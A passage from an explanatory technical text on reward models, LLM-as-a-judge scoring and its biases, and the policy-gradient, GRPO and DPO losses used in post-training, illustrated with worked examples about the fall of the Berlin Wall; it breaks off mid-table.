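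Other researchers still use the Skywork-Reward-V2 series as a baseline. Its 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored highest in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes Skywork's and Nvidia's scalar models as dominant on the standard benchmarks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a higher score on RewardBench 2, but for a hybrid that combines an LLM judge's rubric marks, an overall grade and constraints that a program can check.

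The Skywork models use a standard design, with a scalar head and the Bradley–Terry loss on Llama and Qwen models of at most 8 billion parameters. They differ from other reward models in their data. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million public preference pairs from more than 40 sources and trained on 26 million of them. A language model wrote the prompt, the responses or both in over 99% of the 40 million pairs.

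The selection ran in two stages. In the first, human annotators verified a small "gold" set, and LLM judges prompted with similar gold examples labelled a larger "silver" set. The team trained a reward model on the silver pairs, found the gold pairs it got wrong, retrieved similar pairs for labelling, and repeated the loop eight times. This stage covered fewer than a million pairs.

The second stage involved no human annotation. The team kept a pair if its existing label matched the preference predicted by a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs, and also matched the preference given by either the LLM judges or the best reward model so far. All the pairs that originally had human labels had gone into the first stage, so well over nine in ten of the final 26 million pairs have only automatic labels.

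That small human share seems to matter a lot. In a controlled test on one round of the first stage, filtering new pairs with LLM judges raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with human annotators raised it by 2.3. Showing the LLM judges similar human-labelled examples recovered 0.9 points. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, while those who also had written guidelines for each pair, search engines and strong language models to consult added 3.2. "Human annotation" in this project therefore includes judgments people made with an AI assistant's help, whereas Nvidia's rules forbade such help.

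### Ratings, separate attributes and single steps

Reward models can also be trained on ratings of single responses instead of pairs. Annotators rate each response by itself, for example from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and developers train the head to reproduce the rating by minimising the squared error. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) splits that error into two parts, the error in the differences between responses to the same prompt and the error in the prompt's average score.

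Suppose annotators rate Answer A 4 and Answer C 3, and the model outputs 3 and 2. The difference is right, so the first part is 0. The average is 2.5 instead of 3.5, so the second part is 1. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference, so it would not penalize the error in the average. Ratings therefore carry information about how good the responses to one prompt are compared with responses to another, provided that annotators use the scale consistently.

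When raters score several qualities separately, a reward model can be trained with a head for each one. Nvidia's first HelpSteer dataset, for example, has ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. ArmoRM, an open reward model from 2024, has heads for many such attributes and a small network that weights them according to the prompt. On the Berlin Wall answers, a correctness head should separate B from the other two, and a verbosity head should separate C. The final order of A and C would still depend on the weights, but a developer could see which attribute decided it.

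For problems with a checkable answer, two other variants predict correctness instead of preference. An outcome reward model learns from individual solutions labeled right or wrong, rather than from pairs. It outputs a probability of correctness at every token, and during training the target for every token is the label of the final answer. A process reward model learns from a label on each reasoning step, usually "correct", "neutral" or "incorrect".

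Outcome and process reward models can disagree about the same text. For example, a solution to 12 × 15 might state that 12 × 10 is 130 and 12 × 5 is 50, then add them to get 180. The answer is correct because the two mistakes cancel out. An outcome reward model would have "correct" as its target for every token, while a process reward model would have "incorrect" for the first two steps and "correct" for the third. Step labels identify mistakes that a correct answer hides, but a person or an automated method has to judge every step to produce them.

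Lambert warns that researchers use the term "outcome reward model" loosely. A model trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution is still a Bradley–Terry model. Its labels come from an answer key, but it learns only to rank one response above another.

### Whose preference the score predicts

In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the reward model predicts the log odds that a summary is the better of two, "as judged by our labelers". *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the target more generally as whatever aspects of a response "the annotator or feedback system is using", on the kind of text that the developers sampled. A reward model therefore estimates what one labelling process would prefer, and its estimates are less reliable for inputs that differ from the training data.

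A reward model's scores depend partly on the instructions given to annotators. During training, OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness to the user first, and the reward model learned from those priorities. For the final evaluation, OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was "what we really care about". The annotators had not written the prompts, so they also had to guess what each user wanted.

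For its HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, Nvidia told code annotators to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed an accepted style, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on this dataset chose the working program in 54.8% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, a test that scores only correctness and where guessing would give 50%. A model trained on Nvidia's previous dataset, which excluded code, got the same score. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attention to style explains the low score. The test has only a few dozen coding pairs, so the figure is imprecise, but the explanation fits the annotators' instructions.

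Changing the preference data changes a reward model's scores even when everything else about the model stays the same. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of preference pairs. The model trained on the GPT-4o-labelled Tülu pairs was better at detecting factual errors (75.4% against 62.5%, where guessing gives 25%), while the one trained on Skywork's pairs was better at detecting answers that drift off the question (92.3% against 76.2%). The two sets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their labels, so the labellers may not explain the whole difference. Swapping one reward model for the other would still change what a user measures.

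When a reward model is trained on the Tülu pairs, its score predicts GPT-4o's verdict, so it tracks human preference only to the extent that GPT-4o does. The reward model is in effect an approximation of an LLM judge that is cheaper to run.

If annotators judged the Berlin Wall answers by fluency without checking the date, A and B would win about equally often, and the reward model would minimize its loss by giving them about the same score.

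### Are translation metrics reward models?

Machine translation researchers were training scorers on human ratings before chat models became popular. COMET, the best-known family of these scorers, takes a source sentence, a translation and a reference translation. A multilingual language model encodes the three texts, and a few added layers turn the encodings into one number. Its developers trained it to reproduce human ratings of translations. Later versions called CometKiwi don't use the reference translation.

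CometKiwi meets the definition of a reward model if the source sentence counts as the prompt and the translation as the response. It is a pretrained language model with a new output layer, fine-tuned on human judgments to give a single score. It learned from ratings instead of pairs, but the reward model ArmoRM also learned from ratings. COMET differs from CometKiwi only in needing a reference translation.

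Gehrmann tested the overlap between metrics and reward models by running CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, on the translation part of a multilingual reward model benchmark. The task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. On difficult English-to-Chinese pairs, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. From English into German it scored 68%, against 61% for GPT-4o and 69% for Aya Expanse, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It did much worse into English, with 59% from Chinese against GPT-4o's 77%, and 59% from German against 71%. These results show that a small learned metric can work as a reward model in some languages. They don't show how CometKiwi compares with a reward model that has a scalar head, because the other two models were general language models.

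Learned metrics and reward models also overlap in how they are used. Researchers introduced BLEURT, another learned metric, in 2020 to evaluate text, and within a year others had tried it as a reward in training. Gehrmann sees scope as the main difference. A metric usually covers one task and a defined aspect of quality, so that its scores mean the same thing in different organisations. A general reward model has to handle every kind of request, including those the policy ought to refuse, so its scores reflect the rules of the company that trained it.

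Scope also affects how much factual knowledge a scorer needs. If the task were to translate "Die Berliner Mauer fiel am 9. November 1989" and the translation gave the year as 1961, CometKiwi could in principle detect the error by comparing the translation with the source sentence. A reward model that scores Answer B has no source text to check the year against.

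## LLM judges: a score obtained by prompting

An LLM judge is an existing model given written instructions, so it doesn't need the thousands of preference pairs it takes to train a reward model. The usual name for the method, "LLM-as-a-judge", comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They wanted to compare chat models on open-ended questions, where overlap metrics work badly and human raters are slow and expensive. Other groups were trying the same thing, but Zheng and colleagues studied it systematically, and researchers still work from their list of three biases: position bias, verbosity bias and "self-enhancement bias", in which a judge favours its own answers. They also found that judges were poor at grading mathematics and reasoning.

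### Three formats

In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two responses to the same prompt and names the better one or declares a tie. For Answers A and C about the Berlin Wall, a short prompt could read:

> Question: When did the Berlin Wall fall? Answer 1: It fell on 9 November 1989. Answer 2: The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989, a date that many people around the world still remember as a turning point. Which answer is better? Explain briefly, then finish with "1", "2" or "tie".

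In direct grading, the judge reads one response and scores it on a scale. It grades C in a separate call with the same prompt wording.

> Question: When did the Berlin Wall fall? Answer: It fell on 9 November 1989. Rate the quality of this answer from 1 to 10. Reply with the number only.

In rubric scoring, the judge also scores one response at a time and marks each criterion on a list as met or not met.

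> Question: When did the Berlin Wall fall? Answer: It fell on 9 November 1989. Reply "yes" or "no" to each criterion. (1) The answer gives the date as 9 November 1989. (2) The answer contains material that the question did not ask for.

A should get "yes" and "no", and C should get "yes" twice. Developers can add a reference answer to any of these prompts.

Pairwise comparison makes the judge weigh C's extra clause against A's brevity, while direct grading lets it give both answers an 8. Pairwise verdicts can therefore look more informative than they are. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare and grade 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times each. The average grades within a pair differed by only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges often chose a winner when comparing the answers.

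Pairwise comparison also requires many more judgments as the number of models grows. Ten models form 45 pairs, so each test question needs 45 comparisons, whereas grading each model's answer separately needs only ten grades. But grades depend on what a particular judge treats as an 8, and Zheng and colleagues warn that they may shift when the judge model changes.

A rubric sets out the judging standard as written criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes rubrics as increasingly popular both for benchmarks and for rewards in training. HealthBench, a medical benchmark used in the paper, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria. Whoever writes the criteria largely determines the result. For example, if the second criterion above rewarded historical context instead of identifying unrequested material,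 C would beat A.

### Turning a verdict into a number

Zheng and colleagues prompt the judge to put its final letter or grade in double square brackets so that the verdict is easy to extract. Judges don't always follow the format. In *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), 9% of the open model Gemma 4 31B's replies were unusable when it was asked to choose the more relevant of two passages.

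Reading off one grade also throws information away. The judge is a language model, so it assigns a probability to every grade it could write next. Suppose it assigns these probabilities to A and C:

| | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely grade | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8 | 8.2 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 8 | 7.7 |

The expected grade weights each grade *s* by its probability:

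$$\bar{s} = \sum_{s} s \cdot P(s)$$

A and C have the same most likely grade but different expected grades. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies the information lost by keeping only the most likely grade as a main reason why a judge's grades contradict its pairwise choices. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the expected value consistently outperformed the most likely value in both grading and pairwise comparison.

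The same work found that judges often did better without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning tends to concentrate the probability on one grade, so taking the expected value adds little. However, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with human preferences 7.3 percentage points more often when the prompt required step-by-step analysis. The gains for some other models were too small to distinguish from chance. Reasoning probably helps most when the judge has something to work out, such as a sum.

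For a yes-or-no criterion, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the tokens that express "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no". This gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of just a yes or no. Many commercial providers don't disclose token probabilities, but users of those models can sample the judge several times and average the scores. For example, grades of 8, 8, 9, 7 and 9 would give 8.2.

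Counting pairwise verdicts gives a win rate. If one model's responses win 60 of 100 comparisons, tie 20 and lose 20, its win rate is 70% when a tie counts as half a win. The same responses would have a different win rate against a stronger opponent.

A rubric score is usually a weighted sum. *RAR²* (2026), by Tencent's Hunyuan team and university researchers, uses

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i \max(w_i, 0)}$$

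where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion *i* and $c_i$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. Negative weights penalize unwanted features, and only positive weights count in the denominator. If the correct date has weight 5 and unrequested material has weight −2, A scores 5/5 = 1, C scores 3/5 = 0.6 and B scores 0. Repeated verdicts can replace the single mark. If the judge called C's remark unrequested in three runs out of five, $c_i$ would be 0.6 and C would score 0.76.

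B comes last here because the rubric's author made the date a criterion and supplied the right answer.

### What a judge's score rests on

An LLM judge needs no training data for the scoring task, but its scores still depend on the data used to train the underlying model. The model learned its facts in pretraining, and its developers usually trained it further on human preferences. Zheng and colleagues expected such models to match human tastes because of this preference training. The judge's scores therefore reflect the views of annotators whose instructions the user has normally never seen.

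The responses in the prompt can also mislead a judge that has the relevant knowledge. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 a question about the cost of some books and two wrong answers, $115 and $295. GPT-4 correctly worked out subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and chose the second answer. Given the question by itself, it found the right total, $280.

They then tested remedies on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both answer orders. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. When told to solve the problem first, it accepted a wrong answer in 6, often repeating a mistake from the answers it was grading. When GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate call and its solution was added to the judging prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3. For the Berlin Wall question, getting the reference date from a separate call would likewise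 prevent Answer B's "1961" from influencing it.

### How much the wording matters

The instructions are part of the scorer, and small changes to them can alter its verdicts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a range of judging tasks, each with an original prompt and four paraphrases. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when the same prompt was repeated, but averaged 0.40 across the five wordings.

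Differences in meaning between the prompts and their paraphrases are unlikely to explain most of the drop, because Subasic and colleagues also gave the reworded instructions to ten human annotators, whose kappa was 0.80. Some paraphrases did arguably change the question. For example, "understandable" in one prompt became "clear and easy to comprehend" in its paraphrase, and a dense response could meet only the first criterion.

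Bellibatlu and colleagues found smaller effects with a design that separates wording from random variation. They ran each item through the same judge twice with one instruction and twice with a paraphrase, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The cost of rewording is the agreement between repeats of the same instruction minus the agreement between the two wordings. They pooled the results from up to 24 judges per task:

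| Task | Verdict | Agreement lost to rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Truth of a statement | yes or no | 5.7 |
| Better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 |

Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the grades into "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points. These are raw agreement rates, whereas kappa discounts agreement by chance. This difference accounts for part of the contrast with Subasic and colleagues' result. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports similar stability for one judge, which gave the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations after a change in the output format and an added instruction to reason first. Switching to a different judge model changed more verdicts.

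Rewording the judge's prompt can change many individual verdicts without making the judge better or worse on average. On the three datasets where Subasic and colleagues had human ratings, the best wording improved the correlation with those ratings by at most 0.02 over the original. The effect on model rankings varied by task. Rewording changed a model's rank in 43% of cases on factual questions, but never on one dialogue test. These rankings used only four models and 100 responses per task, so models with similar scores could easily swap ranks.

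Judges also give different verdicts on the same prompt. At the default sampling temperature, an average of 13.6% of Yagubyan's repeated comparisons went against the judge's own majority verdict. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, so comparisons with a clear winner should need fewer repeats.

Subasic and colleagues also tried voting across five wordings of the prompt, keeping a verdict only when more than half of them produced it. The correlation with human ratings rose to between 0.55 and 0.63, from about 0.54 for a simple average. Some of the improvement may come from discarding the cases without a majority, which are probably the hard ones.

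### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice to produce pairs of similar answers, then had three judges compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. All three were biased towards the first answer. When judging a pair of answers about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 described whichever came first as more detailed.

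Zheng and colleagues suspected that the cause lay in the training data or in the way these models process text from left to right, but they tested neither explanation. As a remedy, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. If a judge picks A when A comes first and C when C comes first, the result is a tie. Pombal and colleagues also count a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win, so the two rules can give different win rates from the same verdicts. Under either rule, a tie may come from contradictory verdicts as well as from verdicts that the answers are equally good.

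Randomizing the order requires only one call per pair. The bias then averages out over many comparisons, but position may still determine any single verdict.

Position bias varies widely among newer judges. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes had 21 models judge pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small open model Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when they repeated identical comparisons, so averaging repeated runs in one order would not have revealed its bias. Among the 16 judges tested for consistency, the median share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder *JudgeBench* (2024).

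Soumik, by contrast, calls position bias negligible, at no more than 0.04 in five judges on a scale from −1 to 1. But that test used pairs of identical answers, on which a judge can declare a tie. Zheng and colleagues' judges always did so, yet showed strong position bias on answers that were similar but not identical. Norman and colleagues found a gap of 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Soumik also tested. Running both orders is therefore still a sensible precaution, especially when the responses are close in quality.

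### Between a judge and a reward model

Neither a judge that grades one response at a time nor a reward model with a scalar head can have this kind of position bias. *JudgeBench* uses this to distinguish judges that compare pairs from reward models that score each response independently. By that test, however, a judge that only grades responses one at a time would count as a reward model.

*RightDiff* (2026) instead divides scorers mainly by their training, into general models used as judges without training for the task, scalar reward models, and generative reward models, which are trained to judge in words. Some trained systems are also called judges. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several, including JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus, and Zheng and colleagues themselves tried fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model on votes from Chatbot Arena.

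*Reward Auditor* (2025) describes one common type of generative reward model, which receives fixed instructions, the user's prompt and both responses, then writes an explanation followed by a verdict. The log-probability of the verdict token serves as the reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces the approach back to prompted judges. Developers first improved the prompts, then fine-tuned models on examples and preferences, and more recently turned to reinforcement learning.

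A generative reward model can choose the right response for a bad reason. It might prefer A to B because A is shorter, without noticing that B gives the wrong year. *EnGRICH* (2026) checks for this by comparing the model's critiques with the comments that human annotators wrote for Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data. GPT-5.5 turns the human comments into a checklist, and the claims in the critique are matched to it. The score uses the token F1 formula, with claims in place of words.

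Rubric rewards take a judge into reinforcement learning, usually without training it first. In *RAR²*, the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, a judge marks every criterion for each response, and the weighted score becomes the reward. The policy learns from differences between the 16 scores, so random variation in the judge can look like a difference in quality. For a yes-or-no criterion, let *q* be the probability that the judge marks a given response as meeting it. The variance of a single verdict *v* across responses has two parts:

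$$\operatorname{Var}(v) = \operatorname{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

The first part is real variation between responses, and the second is the judge's inconsistency. Suppose *q* is 0.5 for every response. The first part is then 0 and the second is 0.25, so the criterion can't distinguish better responses from worse ones. If *q* is 0.9 for half of the responses and 0.1 for the rest, the parts are 0.16 and 0.09. The total is 0.25 in both cases, so a developer with only one verdict per response could not tell which criterion is useful.

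The researchers therefore collected several verdicts per response and dropped criteria on which the differences between responses were probably mostly noise. On HealthBench, more than 40% of the criterion signals during training were unstable. Making the judge deterministic made its verdicts more stable, but its agreement with medical experts fell by more than 15%.

The label on a hybrid is a poor guide to its behaviour. Three properties matter more:

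| Scorer | Trained to score | Responses per call | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, pairwise | no | two | prompt and general training |
| Prompted judge, grade or rubric | no | one | prompt and general training |
| Generative reward model, pairwise | yes | two | prompt and scoring data |
| Scalar reward model | yes | one | scoring data |

A scorer that reads two responses in one call can have position bias, however it was trained. A scorer trained on preferences takes its standard from one set of labels. A pairwise generative reward model can have both problems. Developers use a rubric reward as a reward, but it behaves like a judge because its standard is in the prompt and they can change it without retraining.

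A developer who wants an LLM judge to penalize padding can add a sentence to its instructions or a criterion to its rubric. A scalar reward model must instead be trained on new preference pairs in which answers like A beat answers like C. A generative reward model can be given the extra sentence too, but it may still prefer C because of its training.

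## Training losses: what the optimiser minimises

Reward models, LLM judges and overlap metrics all take a response and return a number or verdict about it. A training loss has a different role, which is to give an optimiser a direction in which to change a model's parameters. The optimiser computes the gradient of the loss, a list of how fast the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

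$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Any function of the parameters with a usable gradient can serve as a loss, even if it has nothing to do with text. For example, some developers add the sum of the squared parameters to the loss to keep the parameters small.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the main loss is the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gives to the actual tokens:

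$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is −log 0.25 = 1.386 nats, using the natural logarithm. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, here $e^{1.386} = 4$. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain on average as one choosing among four equally likely tokens. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 also have an average loss of 1.386, so the average doesn't show how well the model predicted each token.

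The network produces a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's raw score is that token's probability, minus 1 if it is the actual token. If the actual token has a probability of 0.25, the derivative for its score is -0.75, so the optimiser raises that score and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities.

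Cross-entropy measures how improbable the training text is under the model, whether or not the text is true. Suppose that after "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November" a model gives "1989" a probability of 0.90 and "1961" a probability of 0.02, with each year as a single token. The loss on the year is 0.105 if the training text has "1989" and 3.912 if it has "1961", as in Answer B. Training on Answer B therefore leads the optimiser to make "1961" more probable.

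The validation loss is the same formula applied to text that the model did not train on. *The COUNT* (2026), for example, averages this loss over 11 sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit and code.

### Training on given text

When developers compute the cross-entropy, they give the model the real preceding tokens at every position, even where the model would have chosen others. This method, called teacher forcing, provides a known target for each prediction. Text the model writes itself has no such targets. If the training text is "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989" and the model starts with "It", the second target can't be "Berlin", because "It Berlin" is ungrammatical.

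In use, however, the model must continue from its own tokens. If it writes "1961", the rest of its answer follows a mistake that is rare in the training text, and the training loss is a poor measure of how well it will recover. This mismatch is called "exposure bias", a name Gehrmann traces to a 2016 paper by Ranzato and colleagues. Developers also trained models on cross-entropy but evaluated them with other metrics. Researchers in translation, captioning and summarization therefore tried training models directly on the overlap scores of the text they generated.

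### Why a score has no gradient

An optimiser can't use BLEU directly as its loss. Suppose a policy gives only two answers to the Berlin Wall question, the right date with probability 0.6 and the wrong one with probability 0.4. A parameter change that raises 0.6 to 0.601 almost never changes which answer the sampling procedure picks, so it almost never changes the BLEU score. The derivative of the score is therefore 0 almost everywhere, and it does not exist at the rare points where the answer switches.

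A judge's verdict has the same problem, and so does a reward model's score. The score is differentiable with respect to the reward model's own parameters, but the policy's parameters affect it only through the choice of tokens. Tokens are discrete, so there is none halfway between "1989" and "1961".

The expected score does change smoothly. Write $s(x, y)$ for the score of a response. Its average over everything the policy might write is

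$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(x, y)$$

If the model gives the right answer with probability 0.6, and the right answer scores 1 and the wrong one 0, then the expected score *J* is 0.6. Raising the probability of the right answer to 0.601 raises *J* to 0.601.

### The policy-gradient estimator

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of an introductory course on reinforcement learning, derives the gradient of this average. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so

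$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y s(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can add up every possible response. But the derivative of log *z* is 1/*z*, which means that $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[s(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

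The right-hand side is an average over responses that the policy itself generates, so developers can estimate it by sampling some responses, scoring each one, and averaging the gradients of their log-probabilities, weighted by the scores. The score doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can come from BLEU, a reward model, a judge or a date check.

Developers usually subtract a baseline *b* from the score, such as the average score for that prompt, and call the result the advantage. This doesn't change the expected gradient. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's responses equals the gradient of 1, which is 0. Subtracting the baseline does make the gradient estimate less noisy. Suppose the two-answer policy has a single parameter θ and gives the right answer with probability σ(θ) = 0.6. The derivative of the log-probability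 is then 0.4 for the right answer and −0.6 for the wrong one.

| | Estimate if the right answer comes up (60%) | Estimate if the wrong answer comes up (40%) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 | 0 × −0.6 = 0 | 0.24 | 0.0384 |
| Baseline of 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | −0.6 × −0.6 = 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.0096 |

Both versions average 0.24, the exact derivative of *J*, but the baseline cuts the variance to a quarter. It also lets the policy learn from wrong answers, which contribute nothing in the first row. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) gives this as a reason why updates are poor without a baseline.

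Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, generates a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, because of this division, the optimiser no longer maximises exactly the average score, which is what developers report. If ρ is the probability of a correct answer and rewards are 1 or 0, the gradient is approximately that of 2 arcsin √ρ instead of ρ. Each prompt therefore gets an extra weight of $1/\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$ compared with plain policy gradients, which is 2 when ρ is 0.5 and 3.3 when ρ is 0.1 or 0.9.

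### A flat loss with a rising reward

Deep-learning software expects a loss to differentiate, so programmers write one whose gradient is the policy gradient with its sign reversed. For a group of *G* responses with advantages $A_i$, the simplest version is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

This is called a surrogate loss. Its gradient is correct for the parameters that generated the responses, but its value is not an estimate of the expected score. If a response has an advantage of −1, its term in the loss falls without limit as the response's probability approaches 0. An optimiser that kept training on the same batch could therefore lower the loss indefinitely by making one bad response less likely, even if a worse one became more likely. OpenAI says that in policy gradients "the loss function means nothing", so it advises programmers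 to watch the average reward instead.

The clearest example is the loss documented in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of a widely used training library. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of a token's probability to a copy of that probability that the software treats as a constant. The ratio always equals 1, but its gradient is the gradient of the token's log-probability. With no KL penalty (the default) and responses of equal length, the loss equals the average advantage with its sign reversed, which is 0 by construction.

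| Rewards of four responses | Average reward | Advantages | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The loss stays at 0 while the average reward rises from 0.25 to 1, so its value doesn't show whether the policy is still learning. In the first two rows, the gradient is generally not zero, so the policy still learns. In the last row, the gradient is zero, as *ExTra* (2026) proves for any group whose rewards are all equal, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

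When responses differ in length, the loss can change even if their quality doesn't. Hugging Face's formula averages over all the tokens in the group. Suppose two responses are right and two are wrong, giving advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the right responses have 10 tokens each and the wrong ones 20, the loss is 0.33. If the lengths are swapped, the loss is −0.33, although the average reward is 0.5 in both cases. The library logs the reward separately.

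Lambert's *Lecture 4* gives a checklist for PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards. Standardised advantages should average close to zero, and the KL divergence from the starting model should grow gradually. The second network's loss should fall, since it is an ordinary prediction error.

A loss term can also have the right value and the wrong gradient. One can estimate the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by averaging $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over sampled responses. If the software then differentiates that average with the samples held fixed, it gets the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which is 0 in expectation. The term then estimates the divergence correctly but does nothing on average to reduce it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found open-source projects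 and papers that differentiate KL estimates directly in the loss, which generally gives the wrong gradient.

### A reward model's loss and its output

A reward model's loss measures how well its scores fit the labels on preference pairs. Its output is the score it gives to one response, which can be computed without a label. Developers normally keep the reward model's parameters fixed during reinforcement learning, so a rising reward means that the policy's responses are scoring higher and is not evidence that the reward model fits people's preferences any better.

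A reward model's lowest possible loss depends on how much the annotators agree. If 70% of them prefer A to C, the average loss on that pair cannot fall below 0.611, which is only slightly better than the 0.693 from giving both answers the same score. If everyone prefers A, the loss can approach 0, so a loss of 0.62 would be close to the minimum on the first kind of pair and far from it on the second.

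### From the KL penalty to a loss on preference pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the usual objective of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

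The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, so both terms fit under one average:

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total over all responses, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$, makes it one:

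$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

In terms of this distribution, the objective is

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The second term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. The table shows the calculation for a policy that can give only the three Berlin Wall answers, with invented rewards and β = 1.

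| | Reference policy | Reward | Reference × e^reward | Best policy | Log of best ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
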